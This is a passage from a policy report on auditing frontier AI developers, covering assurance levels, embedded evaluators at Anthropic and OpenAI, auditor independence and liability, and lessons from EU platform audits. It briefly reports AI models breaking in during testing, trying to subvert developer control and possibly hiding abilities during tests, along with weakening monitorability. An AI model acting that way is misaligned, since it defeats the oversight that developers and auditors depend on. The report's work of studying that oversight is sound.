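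Matching documents are also weaker evidence than they used to be. A person would have needed days to forge a test plan, 1,000 plausible raw answers and a reviewer's memo that all agreed, but an AI agent can write them in minutes. So the auditor should give less weight to whether the documents match and more to whether each came from a system that whoever wrote the others couldn't control.

Companies also use AI to search their own records, and the search can be incomplete. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent for the transcript scan that missed one of Claude's four break-ins. An agent will miss any incident recorded in a folder it doesn't open. An auditor can reduce this risk by getting a list of folders from the storage system and comparing it with the folders the agent searched.

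A company may ask a model to review the case for its own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review might catch mistakes, but an auditor should count it as evidence from inside the company. Auditors may also find it harder to learn from what agents write as they work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

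### How much each level of audit takes on trust

No auditor can check everything, so readers need to know what the auditor assumed. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The readiness dates and costs below are their estimates from January 2026, and they consider the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness | Cost |
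|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks testing one system, with some internal information | Most of what the company says, including about training | Feasible, after early pilots | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with internal documents, log samples, compute records and interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
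| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with major investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that allow for active deception, plus unannounced inspections | That the chips and cryptographic tools are sound, and that nobody has invented a new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with major investment | Several million dollars a year |

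Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible for now.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for a records audit. At AAL-1, the auditor might notice that the documents don't mention a test that a policy requires, but would usually miss a difference between the documents and what staff did. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations, confirms that the model being examined is the one in use, and can catch a company that published only its best results. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that a developer followed its approval process for a particular release, which is much of what the Illinois audit requires, but could still miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud. The auditor would expect to find a large hidden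 run only at AAL-3, with good accounting of computing power.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using the higher levels where a company has a lot to gain from cutting corners. Frontier developers fit that description, since a few weeks' lead over a competitor can be worth a great deal. The first mandatory audits will therefore probably have to assume good faith from companies with strong reasons to hide a bad result. Auditors should state that assumption in their reports, because "we found no undisclosed models" means much less if the auditor had no way to find one.

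### What METR learned from evidence the public couldn't see

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates how omitted evidence can change a reader's opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues examined the section on misalignment, which covers models acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

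The reviewers had the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to believe Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public version was true, its readers would have had too favourable an impression.

The reviewers worked only from that internal report, so their review was closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. If Anthropic's staff had left a damaging example out of both versions, the reviewers probably wouldn't have known. An auditor could look for omitted examples by asking for the monitoring system's full list of alerts and checking whether the report's examples were a fair selection.

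Outside evidence can also support a company's claim when its own records are inadequate. METR's review of the February risk report concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the claim that its models posed very little risk from automating research and development. For example, the survey sample was too small and the questions were too broad. METR still agreed with the claim, partly because of its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field in the months since its release.

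Even an auditor with extensive access may be unsure what genuine records mean. METR saw a large amount of confidential evidence for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

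## Who could conduct the audits, and how they could stay independent

An auditor of AI records has to trace an approval through a company's systems and judge whether the test it was based on was any good. Few organisations can do both well, and those that come closest often have ties to the developers. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would too.

### The candidates

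Brundage and colleagues list several possible auditors: companies and nonprofits that specialise in assessing AI, accounting and law firms, security testers, government bodies, and combinations of these. The table compares the main ones, along with the bodies that certify companies against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Audit skill | Capacity | Access | Main conflict |
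|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Limited on frontier models | Strong on sampling and controls | Large | By contract, with long experience of confidential records | Consulting work for the same developers |
| Specialist evaluators | Strong | Still developing | Small | Already inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Friends, shares or future access at the developers |
| Certification bodies | Mostly general | Strong on procedures | Large, but not for frontier AI | Usually short visits | Clients can switch to a more lenient certifier |
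| Government inspectors | Varies by agency | Strong in older regulated industries | Depends on the budget | Can have legal powers | Political pressure |
| Consortia | Strong if specialists do the technical work | Strong if an audit firm leads | Larger than a specialist's alone | One contract can cover several teams | One member's conflict affects the whole audit |

In the earlier example, engineers fine-tuned a model after its weapons test and approval. An accountant would probably notice the dates but might believe the engineers if they said the change was too small to matter. A specialist evaluator would want to test the model again but might not think to check whether the deployment log was complete.

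A consortium could cover both gaps. An accounting firm might lead the audit and check the approvals, while a specialist evaluator repeats the weapons test. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, but they note that it could be a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work. For adequacy assessments, the FRONTIER Act guards against this by holding subcontractors to the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest as the IVO (the licensed assessor) that hired them, but it has no such rule for compliance audits.

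Government inspectors don't depend on fees from the companies they inspect, and a legislature can give them the power to demand records. But agencies may struggle to match developers' salaries, and a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may prefer a lenient report. Inspectors would be most useful where private auditors have no legal right to see the records. Brundage and colleagues expect that the most demanding audits would need government involvement, partly because they would touch on national security information.

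### What internal auditors can add

Some companies have internal auditors, who check the work of other departments. They work at the company all year, so they can find a late approval soon after it happens and get the process fixed before many more are late. They also know where the company keeps its records, which could save an outside auditor weeks.

Outside reviewers already use internal reviews as evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review among its evidence on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The evidence also included answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. An outside auditor should repeat part of any internal work before relying on it. For example, if internal auditors checked several thousand approvals, the outside auditor could recheck a random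 sample of them.

Internal auditors can't replace outside ones, because the company they audit decides their pay, budget and promotions, and they may own shares in it. If they find that the head of safety approved a model without reading the test results, their managers can keep the finding inside the company. Brundage and colleagues think internal audits aren't independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

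### The rules on independence and competence

The Illinois legislation and the federal bill set almost identical rules for compliance auditors. The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its personnel have.

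The competence rule is easy to meet. An accounting firm that had hired two safety researchers for an earlier project might qualify, even if neither worked on the audit. Nobody approves the auditor in advance. The Illinois Attorney General could perhaps argue afterwards that an incompetent audit didn't satisfy the law and seek a fine from the developer, but by then a year's audit would have been wasted.

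Neither text defines "financial interest." The term clearly covers an audit firm that owns shares in the developer. It may not cover a firm that sells the developer $20 million of consulting a year, even though that firm would risk losing far more than its audit fee by writing a harsh report. It is also unclear whether one employee's shares count as the firm's interest. The duty to disclose personnel conflicts suggests that the drafters expected some auditors to have such conflicts.

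Brundage and colleagues would go further by barring lead auditors from holding direct shares in the developer and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would also have audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing, and require a cooling-off period for people moving between a developer and an auditor. They accept that strict rules could exclude too many experts, since many hold shares in AI companies and former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs. As a compromise, someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit.

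The federal rules for IVOs are stricter. To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of its client. It must also submit a plan covering its methods, staff qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary for AI Security must find every element of the plan adequate. IVOs would also have to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill's ban on payment tied to results appears only in the section on compliance audits, so the Under Secretary would have to extend it to IVOs through the conflict-of-interest regulations.

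### When an IVO would lose its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that impairs its work, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if it failed in its other duties under the bill.

The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to mitigate catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It could keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't apply that remedy. For example, an IVO could keep its licence if it told a developer to restrict a model's access to laboratory equipment, and the developer ignored the advice and the model failed as a result. If the IVO had missed the problem, it would lose its licence even if it had worked carefully.

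This gives IVOs a strong reason to be strict, which partly offsets their wish to please the client. But it could also encourage defensive reports. An IVO that recommends 200 corrections is more likely to have included the one that later proves important, but the developer may not be able to tell which five are urgent. The rule could also be hard to enforce. If only two IVOs had licences and one lost its licence, the other would have to assess all the very large developers or leave some without an assessor. An official might therefore hesitate to revoke a licence, even though the bill makes revocation compulsory.

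### Licensing or an open market

Any audit law faces a choice that Anthropic's draft bill raised, between screening auditors and having enough of them. In an open market, the developer decides who is competent and may prefer an auditor who asks fewer questions, but methods that officials don't yet understand can still be tried. Under licensing, an Under Secretary could reward friendly assessors and keep out critics, although the bill provides for expert panels to advise on each decision.

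Licensing makes most sense for adequacy assessments, because outsiders can't easily check a judgment about whether safeguards are good enough. A compliance finding is easier to check. If one auditor reports that all eight releases had approvals, another can look at the same approvals. For compliance audits, it would probably be enough to let any qualified firm register and then have someone inspect a share of its work. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require compliance auditors to be licensed, but it doesn't provide for inspections of them either.

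The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. Congress would therefore learn of a shortage, but perhaps only after developers have failed to find an assessor.

### Should anyone be able to sue the assessor?

The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave IVOs immunity from lawsuits, and the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives in July keeps it. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally, for a wrongful purpose and without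 justification, and disregarded an obvious and very great risk. Anyone suing would need clear and convincing evidence, and couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

| What happened | Could the victims sue the IVO? |
|---|---|
| The IVO carelessly missed a disabled safeguard, and people died | No |
| The IVO knowingly hid the problem, and a cyberattack caused $2 billion in damage but no injuries | No |
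| The IVO knowingly hid the problem, and people died | Yes, if they could prove wilful misconduct |

The second case is hard to defend. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but it fines only developers. A dishonest IVO would lose its licence and might be prosecuted under general laws against lying to the government, but it wouldn't have to compensate anyone.

There is a reasonable case for giving assessors some protection from liability. Suppose an assessor earned $1 million from an audit, roughly the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, and had a one in 1,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion. Its expected loss would be $1 million a year, equal to the whole fee. A small nonprofit couldn't absorb a $1 billion loss, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. Without protection, only large firms might accept the work, and they might add so many reservations to their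 reports that readers would learn little.

A cap on damages for carelessness would solve this problem without protecting dishonest assessors. The law could limit those damages to, say, ten times the assessor's annual fee, and set no limit when the assessor knew a finding was false. The immunity doesn't cover compliance auditors, and Illinois gives its auditors no immunity. Their liability would depend on their contracts and on ordinary state law.

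### Why choosing and paying matters

A ban on fees that depend on an audit's findings is necessary but weak. An auditor paid $1 million regardless of the findings still has a reason to please the developer, who will choose next year's auditor. Brundage and colleagues make this point and add that an auditor may fear losing access. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

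One remedy in other industries is to limit how much an auditor earns from a single client, usually to 10% or 15% of the auditor's total fees. This limit would be hard to meet in such a small market. A firm with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and ten to reach 10%. If only five companies met the federal definition of a very large developer, an IVO that audited only those companies, for equal fees, would earn at least 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI. Large accounting firms could meet it easily because of their other business, but that business may include consulting for the same developers.

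### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a study of factories in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

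- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

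The plants also polluted less, because they could no longer buy a clean report and had to worry about what the regulator would do. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

Much of this should apply to AI audits, because developers have the same incentive to hire lenient auditors, and auditors have the same incentive to be lenient. But the researchers tested the changes together, so a legislature that adopted only central payment couldn't count on the same result. The two markets also differ in important ways.

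| Part of the trial | In Gujarat | For frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors | A few developers and a few auditors, some with conflicts |
| Central payment | A fixed fee for a standard set of measurements | Harder to price, because audits differ in size |
| Repeated checks | An engineer could measure the same chimney again | Easy for approvals and hashes, hard for judgments about risk |
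| Consequences | A regulator that could penalise plants | In Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation |

Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. An auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of that work. A regulator could instead choose an auditor at random from those without a conflict of interest and appoint it for three or four years. The developer couldn't dismiss the auditor during that term for an unwelcome report. This would prevent the developer from choosing its own auditor even if only three were eligible.

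Repeat checks are easier to adopt because the FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If the Under Secretary ordered these assessments at random as well as after complaints, every IVO would know that someone might repeat its work.

### What inspectors find in financial audits

Financial audits can fall short even under detailed rules. The PCAOB found at least one serious deficiency in 39% of the audits it reviewed in its 2024 inspections, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Such a deficiency means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits.

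AI auditors will have less settled standards and less experience than financial auditors, so their rate of serious deficiencies is unlikely to be lower in the first years. If each of ten AI audits had a 20% chance of a serious deficiency, the chance of at least one would be 89%. With only ten audits a year, an AI regulator could inspect them all, whereas the PCAOB can inspect only a fraction of financial audits.

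Inspecting auditors can't make up for a lack of knowledge about how to audit AI, though. An inspector who finds no evidence for an auditor's conclusion about a bank loan can look up what the auditor should have done. But if the conclusion is about whether a model hid its abilities during a test, experts may disagree on what evidence would have been enough.

### The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

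In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, partly so they could verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, in October. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and fewer rights to publish.

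OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, listing Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

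The journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports Anthropic's terms on redaction, quoting the company's announcement. These terms differ from OpenAI's in several ways.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can they examine? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can | What each has agreed with OpenAI |
| Who decides whether to publish? | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
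| What can the company redact? | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
| Can they discuss the limits? | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

METR's terms are much better than those for its earlier reviews, some of which Anthropic could veto. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that access within an agreed scope doesn't keep that promise. The difference matters for a records audit because a team that may examine only alignment tests could discover that a test was poor, but not that the company had released another model without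 any test.

None of these arrangements is yet a records audit of the kind Illinois will require, though METR's role at Anthropic comes close. Most of the work concerns how models behave and whether the company's tests are sound. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, as an auditor would. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

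### How independent are they?

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators place inside big banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

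Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR has published several findings unwelcome to Anthropic, which is good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But readers can't know what a more distant reviewer would have written. METR could reduce this doubt by keeping anyone with a close friend or partner at Anthropic off the team that reviews the company.

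The point about authority is stronger. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, METR could say so publicly. The risk of embarrassment might deter the company from ending it, depending on how much it still cared about its reputation for safety. A legal duty to have an auditor for a fixed term would be more reliable.

METR also works at both companies, so it can compare their practices, and a weakness it finds at one may help it know where to look at the other. However, if METR tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, it may do so at both companies. Each company will also want assurance that its secrets won't reach the other.

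Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If part of Anthropic's money went into a business that Accenture owned, Illinois might well consider it a financial interest and bar Accenture from conducting the mandatory audit. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust the technology.

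### Are there enough auditors?

The teams now at work allow a rough estimate of how many specialists the audits would need. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will provide two person-years of work in four months. METR's six at Anthropic would provide six person-years in a year if they all worked there full time. The estimate assumes that ten developers each need a compliance audit of two to six person-years, and that five of them also need an IVO with a permanent team of six.

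Compliance audits: 10 × 2 to 6 = 20 to 60 person-years

Adequacy assessments: 5 × 6 = 30 person-years

Total: 50 to 90 person-years a year

The Apollo and METR teams together provide about eight. Supply is larger than that, because this figure leaves out Accenture, Goodfire, SecureBio, Transluce and METR's staff at OpenAI. Even so, demand is probably several times what specialist evaluators can offer today. These evaluators also have other work, and some experts would have to stand aside because they own shares in the developer.

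Ordinary auditors could do much of the work, since comparing approval dates or confirming invoices doesn't require a machine learning researcher. If they did half of it, the audits would need 25 to 45 specialists. This is the best argument for consortia, and it makes the first Illinois audits in 2028 look feasible, though thinly staffed.

Qualified auditors seem scarcer than money. The planned investment by Anthropic and Accenture of at least $400 million a year could employ 800 people at $500,000 each. But a new employee can't learn to judge a dangerous-capability test in a few months, and the science is unsettled. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's methods and independence. Most people with the right experience gained it at a developer, so rapid hiring would probably bring in more auditors who own shares in a developer and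 have friends there.

### An audit board

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar AI board that would write audit standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and remove those who do it badly. It could also run a public register showing each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest results. They expect the board to take time to set up because it would need new laws, and suggest that investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for independent reviews of audit quality in the meantime.

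Some voluntary standards already exist, such as AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum. It says that payment shouldn't depend on results and that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. An auditor who ignored it would lose some credibility but could keep working.

A board could come under the influence of the industry it oversees, especially if most experts have worked at a developer. The law that created the PCAOB reserves only two of the board's five seats for accountants. An AI board could likewise limit how many members have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one, and hire technical staff to advise the rest.

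### A common fund

A board could also collect the money for audits and choose the auditors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. US listed companies and brokers already fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, and Illinois will charge each large developer its share of the cost of administering the state's Act. Illinois would have to amend the Act to pay for audits this way, because the Act requires each developer to hire its own auditor.

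The hardest detail is how to divide the bill. For example, a $5 million fund might have two contributors. One spends $30 billion on AI development and is part of a conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue. The other spends $20 billion and has $10 billion in revenue.

| Basis for the fee | Conglomerate pays | AI company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $4.88 million | $0.12 million |
| AI development spending | $3 million | $2 million |

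AI development spending is the fairer basis, because a conglomerate's sales of phones or advertising don't make its models harder to audit. The FRONTIER Act already defines this spending for its thresholds, so a fund could use that definition.

Whoever runs the fund also has to be independent. If developers controlled it through a trade association, they would again be choosing their auditors, only collectively. A government department could run it, but might cut the budget after a report that embarrassed the government. A board funded by a guaranteed fee, whose members serve fixed terms, would be better protected from both developers and the government. Until such a board exists, developers could voluntarily give their auditors multi-year contracts and publish the terms, including the fee and the grounds for dismissal.

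## How existing audit regimes for algorithms have worked

The first mandatory audits of frontier developers will have no direct precedent, but online platforms, employers and Facebook have been through comparable audits, with mixed results. Auditors have caught late notices and missing documents but have often avoided harder questions, such as whether a platform understood its own risks.

| Regime | Subject | Auditor | Interval | Published |
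|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Whether very large platforms and search engines meet their legal duties | A firm the platform hires and pays | Yearly | The report, with redactions, and the platform's response |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Whether hiring tools favour one sex, race or ethnicity | An independent auditor | Yearly | A summary of the results |
| EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Usually the developer itself | Before sale and after substantial changes | Basic details in a database, but not the assessment |
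| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | Yearly visits, with a new certificate every three years | Usually just the certificate |
| Facebook's 2011 privacy order | Facebook's privacy programme | An accounting firm | Every two years | Redacted copies, after information requests |

### The EU's yearly platform audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large, and Article 37 requires their operators to have an independent audit at least once a year. The operator pays for the audit (Google, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). The auditor checks dozens of duties, ranging from narrow ones, such as telling people what the platform decided about a post they reported, to very broad ones, such as assessing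 and reducing "systemic risks" like the spread of illegal content.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets audit rules on several points that Illinois leaves open. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, and each audit period must begin when the last one ended. The platform must give access to data, staff, premises and computer systems without undue delay, and the auditor must justify the size of each sample. The report must include the contract between the platform and the auditor as an annex.

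For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks. "Negative" means it didn't comply. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if any conclusion is negative.

This rule makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing platforms. Suppose a platform has 80 duties and an independent 2% chance of failing each one.

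Chance of passing all 80 = 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 20%

Four out of five such platforms would receive a negative opinion despite meeting nearly all their duties, the same opinion as a platform that failed half of them. Illinois avoids this problem by testing whether a developer "substantially complied", but readers of an Illinois report will still need the result for each requirement.

A platform that doesn't get a positive opinion from its auditor has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

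### Results of the first three rounds

Nineteen platforms and search engines published audits in late 2024, and 23 did so in 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the audit system works.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinions that were negative | 84% | 83% |
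| Duties judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties judged negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative on telling people the outcome of their reports | 15% | 43% |
| Negative on manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Negative on recommender systems | 13–25%, depending on the duty | 0% |

In 2025 only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, while Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their first reports by December 2025.

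The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may overstate the improvement. Each year's percentages add up to 100 without the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so KPMG evidently left those duties out. If auditors failed a platform on 11 of 100 duties one year and declined to judge five of those 11 the next, the negative share would fall to about 6% (six of 95) even though the platform had fixed nothing. Some of the fall probably did come from repairs, since many platforms added missing procedures between the rounds.

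Reports from the third round were still arriving at the beginning of December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, a finding Pornhub could not keep out of the report.

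### Auditing platforms against their own definitions

Much of the DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently", which somebody has to define. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY, which audited Facebook, copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where it had them. Facebook had defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It had defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to offenders, but found no case in which EY rejected one of Facebook's interpretations.

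This was because EY and Meta, Facebook's parent company, had agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation and that Meta would define ambiguous terms. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts the platform's reading of the law audits compliance with that reading instead of with the DSA.

The Commission's rules give the auditors some support. Under these rules, the audit criteria should be based on the platform's benchmarks, and an auditor who finds the platform compliant by those benchmarks but has remarks on them should conclude "positive with comments". A platform with a lax benchmark can therefore pass with mild criticism. Holznagel thinks the rules only mean that auditors should use compatible measurements, which is a reasonable reading but not the obvious one. The Commission could settle the matter by requiring a negative conclusion whenever a benchmark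 is weaker than the law.

The same weakness affected audits of one of the most important duties, the ban on showing advertising based on profiling to anyone the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first audits of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in *Beyond the Checkbox*. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors accepted a user's stated age as reasonable certainty, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 counted as an adult. YouTube's auditors said they had validated how the platform sorts minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate. The auditors reached a positive conclusion in both cases.

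Solarova and colleagues also noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their work tended to reach less favorable conclusions about the platforms. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, wrote that it couldn't determine whether users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the audit period, because it didn't have evidence on every change to the system. YouTube's auditors checked the recommendations before and after changing a setting, and concluded that the setting worked. This difference doesn't show that YouTube's controls were better, and a regulator who compared only the conclusions would reward the auditor who looked less closely.

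Solarova and colleagues propose creating test accounts that behave like real users and recording what the platform shows them. An auditor could run 500 accounts with a stated age of 19 that watch videos about school exams and teenage celebrities, then count the personalised advertisements they receive. This could catch failures that a review of documents would miss. They cite earlier research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

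The auditors may have done more testing than these studies found. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, and confidential annexes might describe further tests. But Holznagel reports that EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. EY's reason was that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may introduce bias, which is a better reason to test them than to exclude them. The Commission's rules require tests only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary, so auditors can easily avoid testing.

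### What auditors do when the regulator is investigating

In the first round of DSA audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the main ones on systemic risk, because the Commission was already investigating them. EY argued that the Commission might have significant contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that an industry group of audit firms recommends this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them.

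The auditors' concern is understandable, because a positive conclusion followed by a large fine would have misled everyone who relied on it. But they could have reported what they found and disclosed the investigation. The Commission's rules let an auditor explain why it couldn't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, but Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty because compliance with it is under investigation. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert wrote that, as of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

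On December 3, 2026, after an investigation that began in April 2024, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta hadn't properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission says the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. EY had given no conclusion on these duties in the first round of audits, so the public waited two more years for an outside opinion on them.

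FTI, which audited X in the first round, did judge duties that the Commission was investigating. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found that X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. FTI also couldn't verify that X had kept the documents supporting its risk assessment, so it gave no conclusion on that duty. The report that X (2024) published says that it omits any duty for which FTI had too little evidence.

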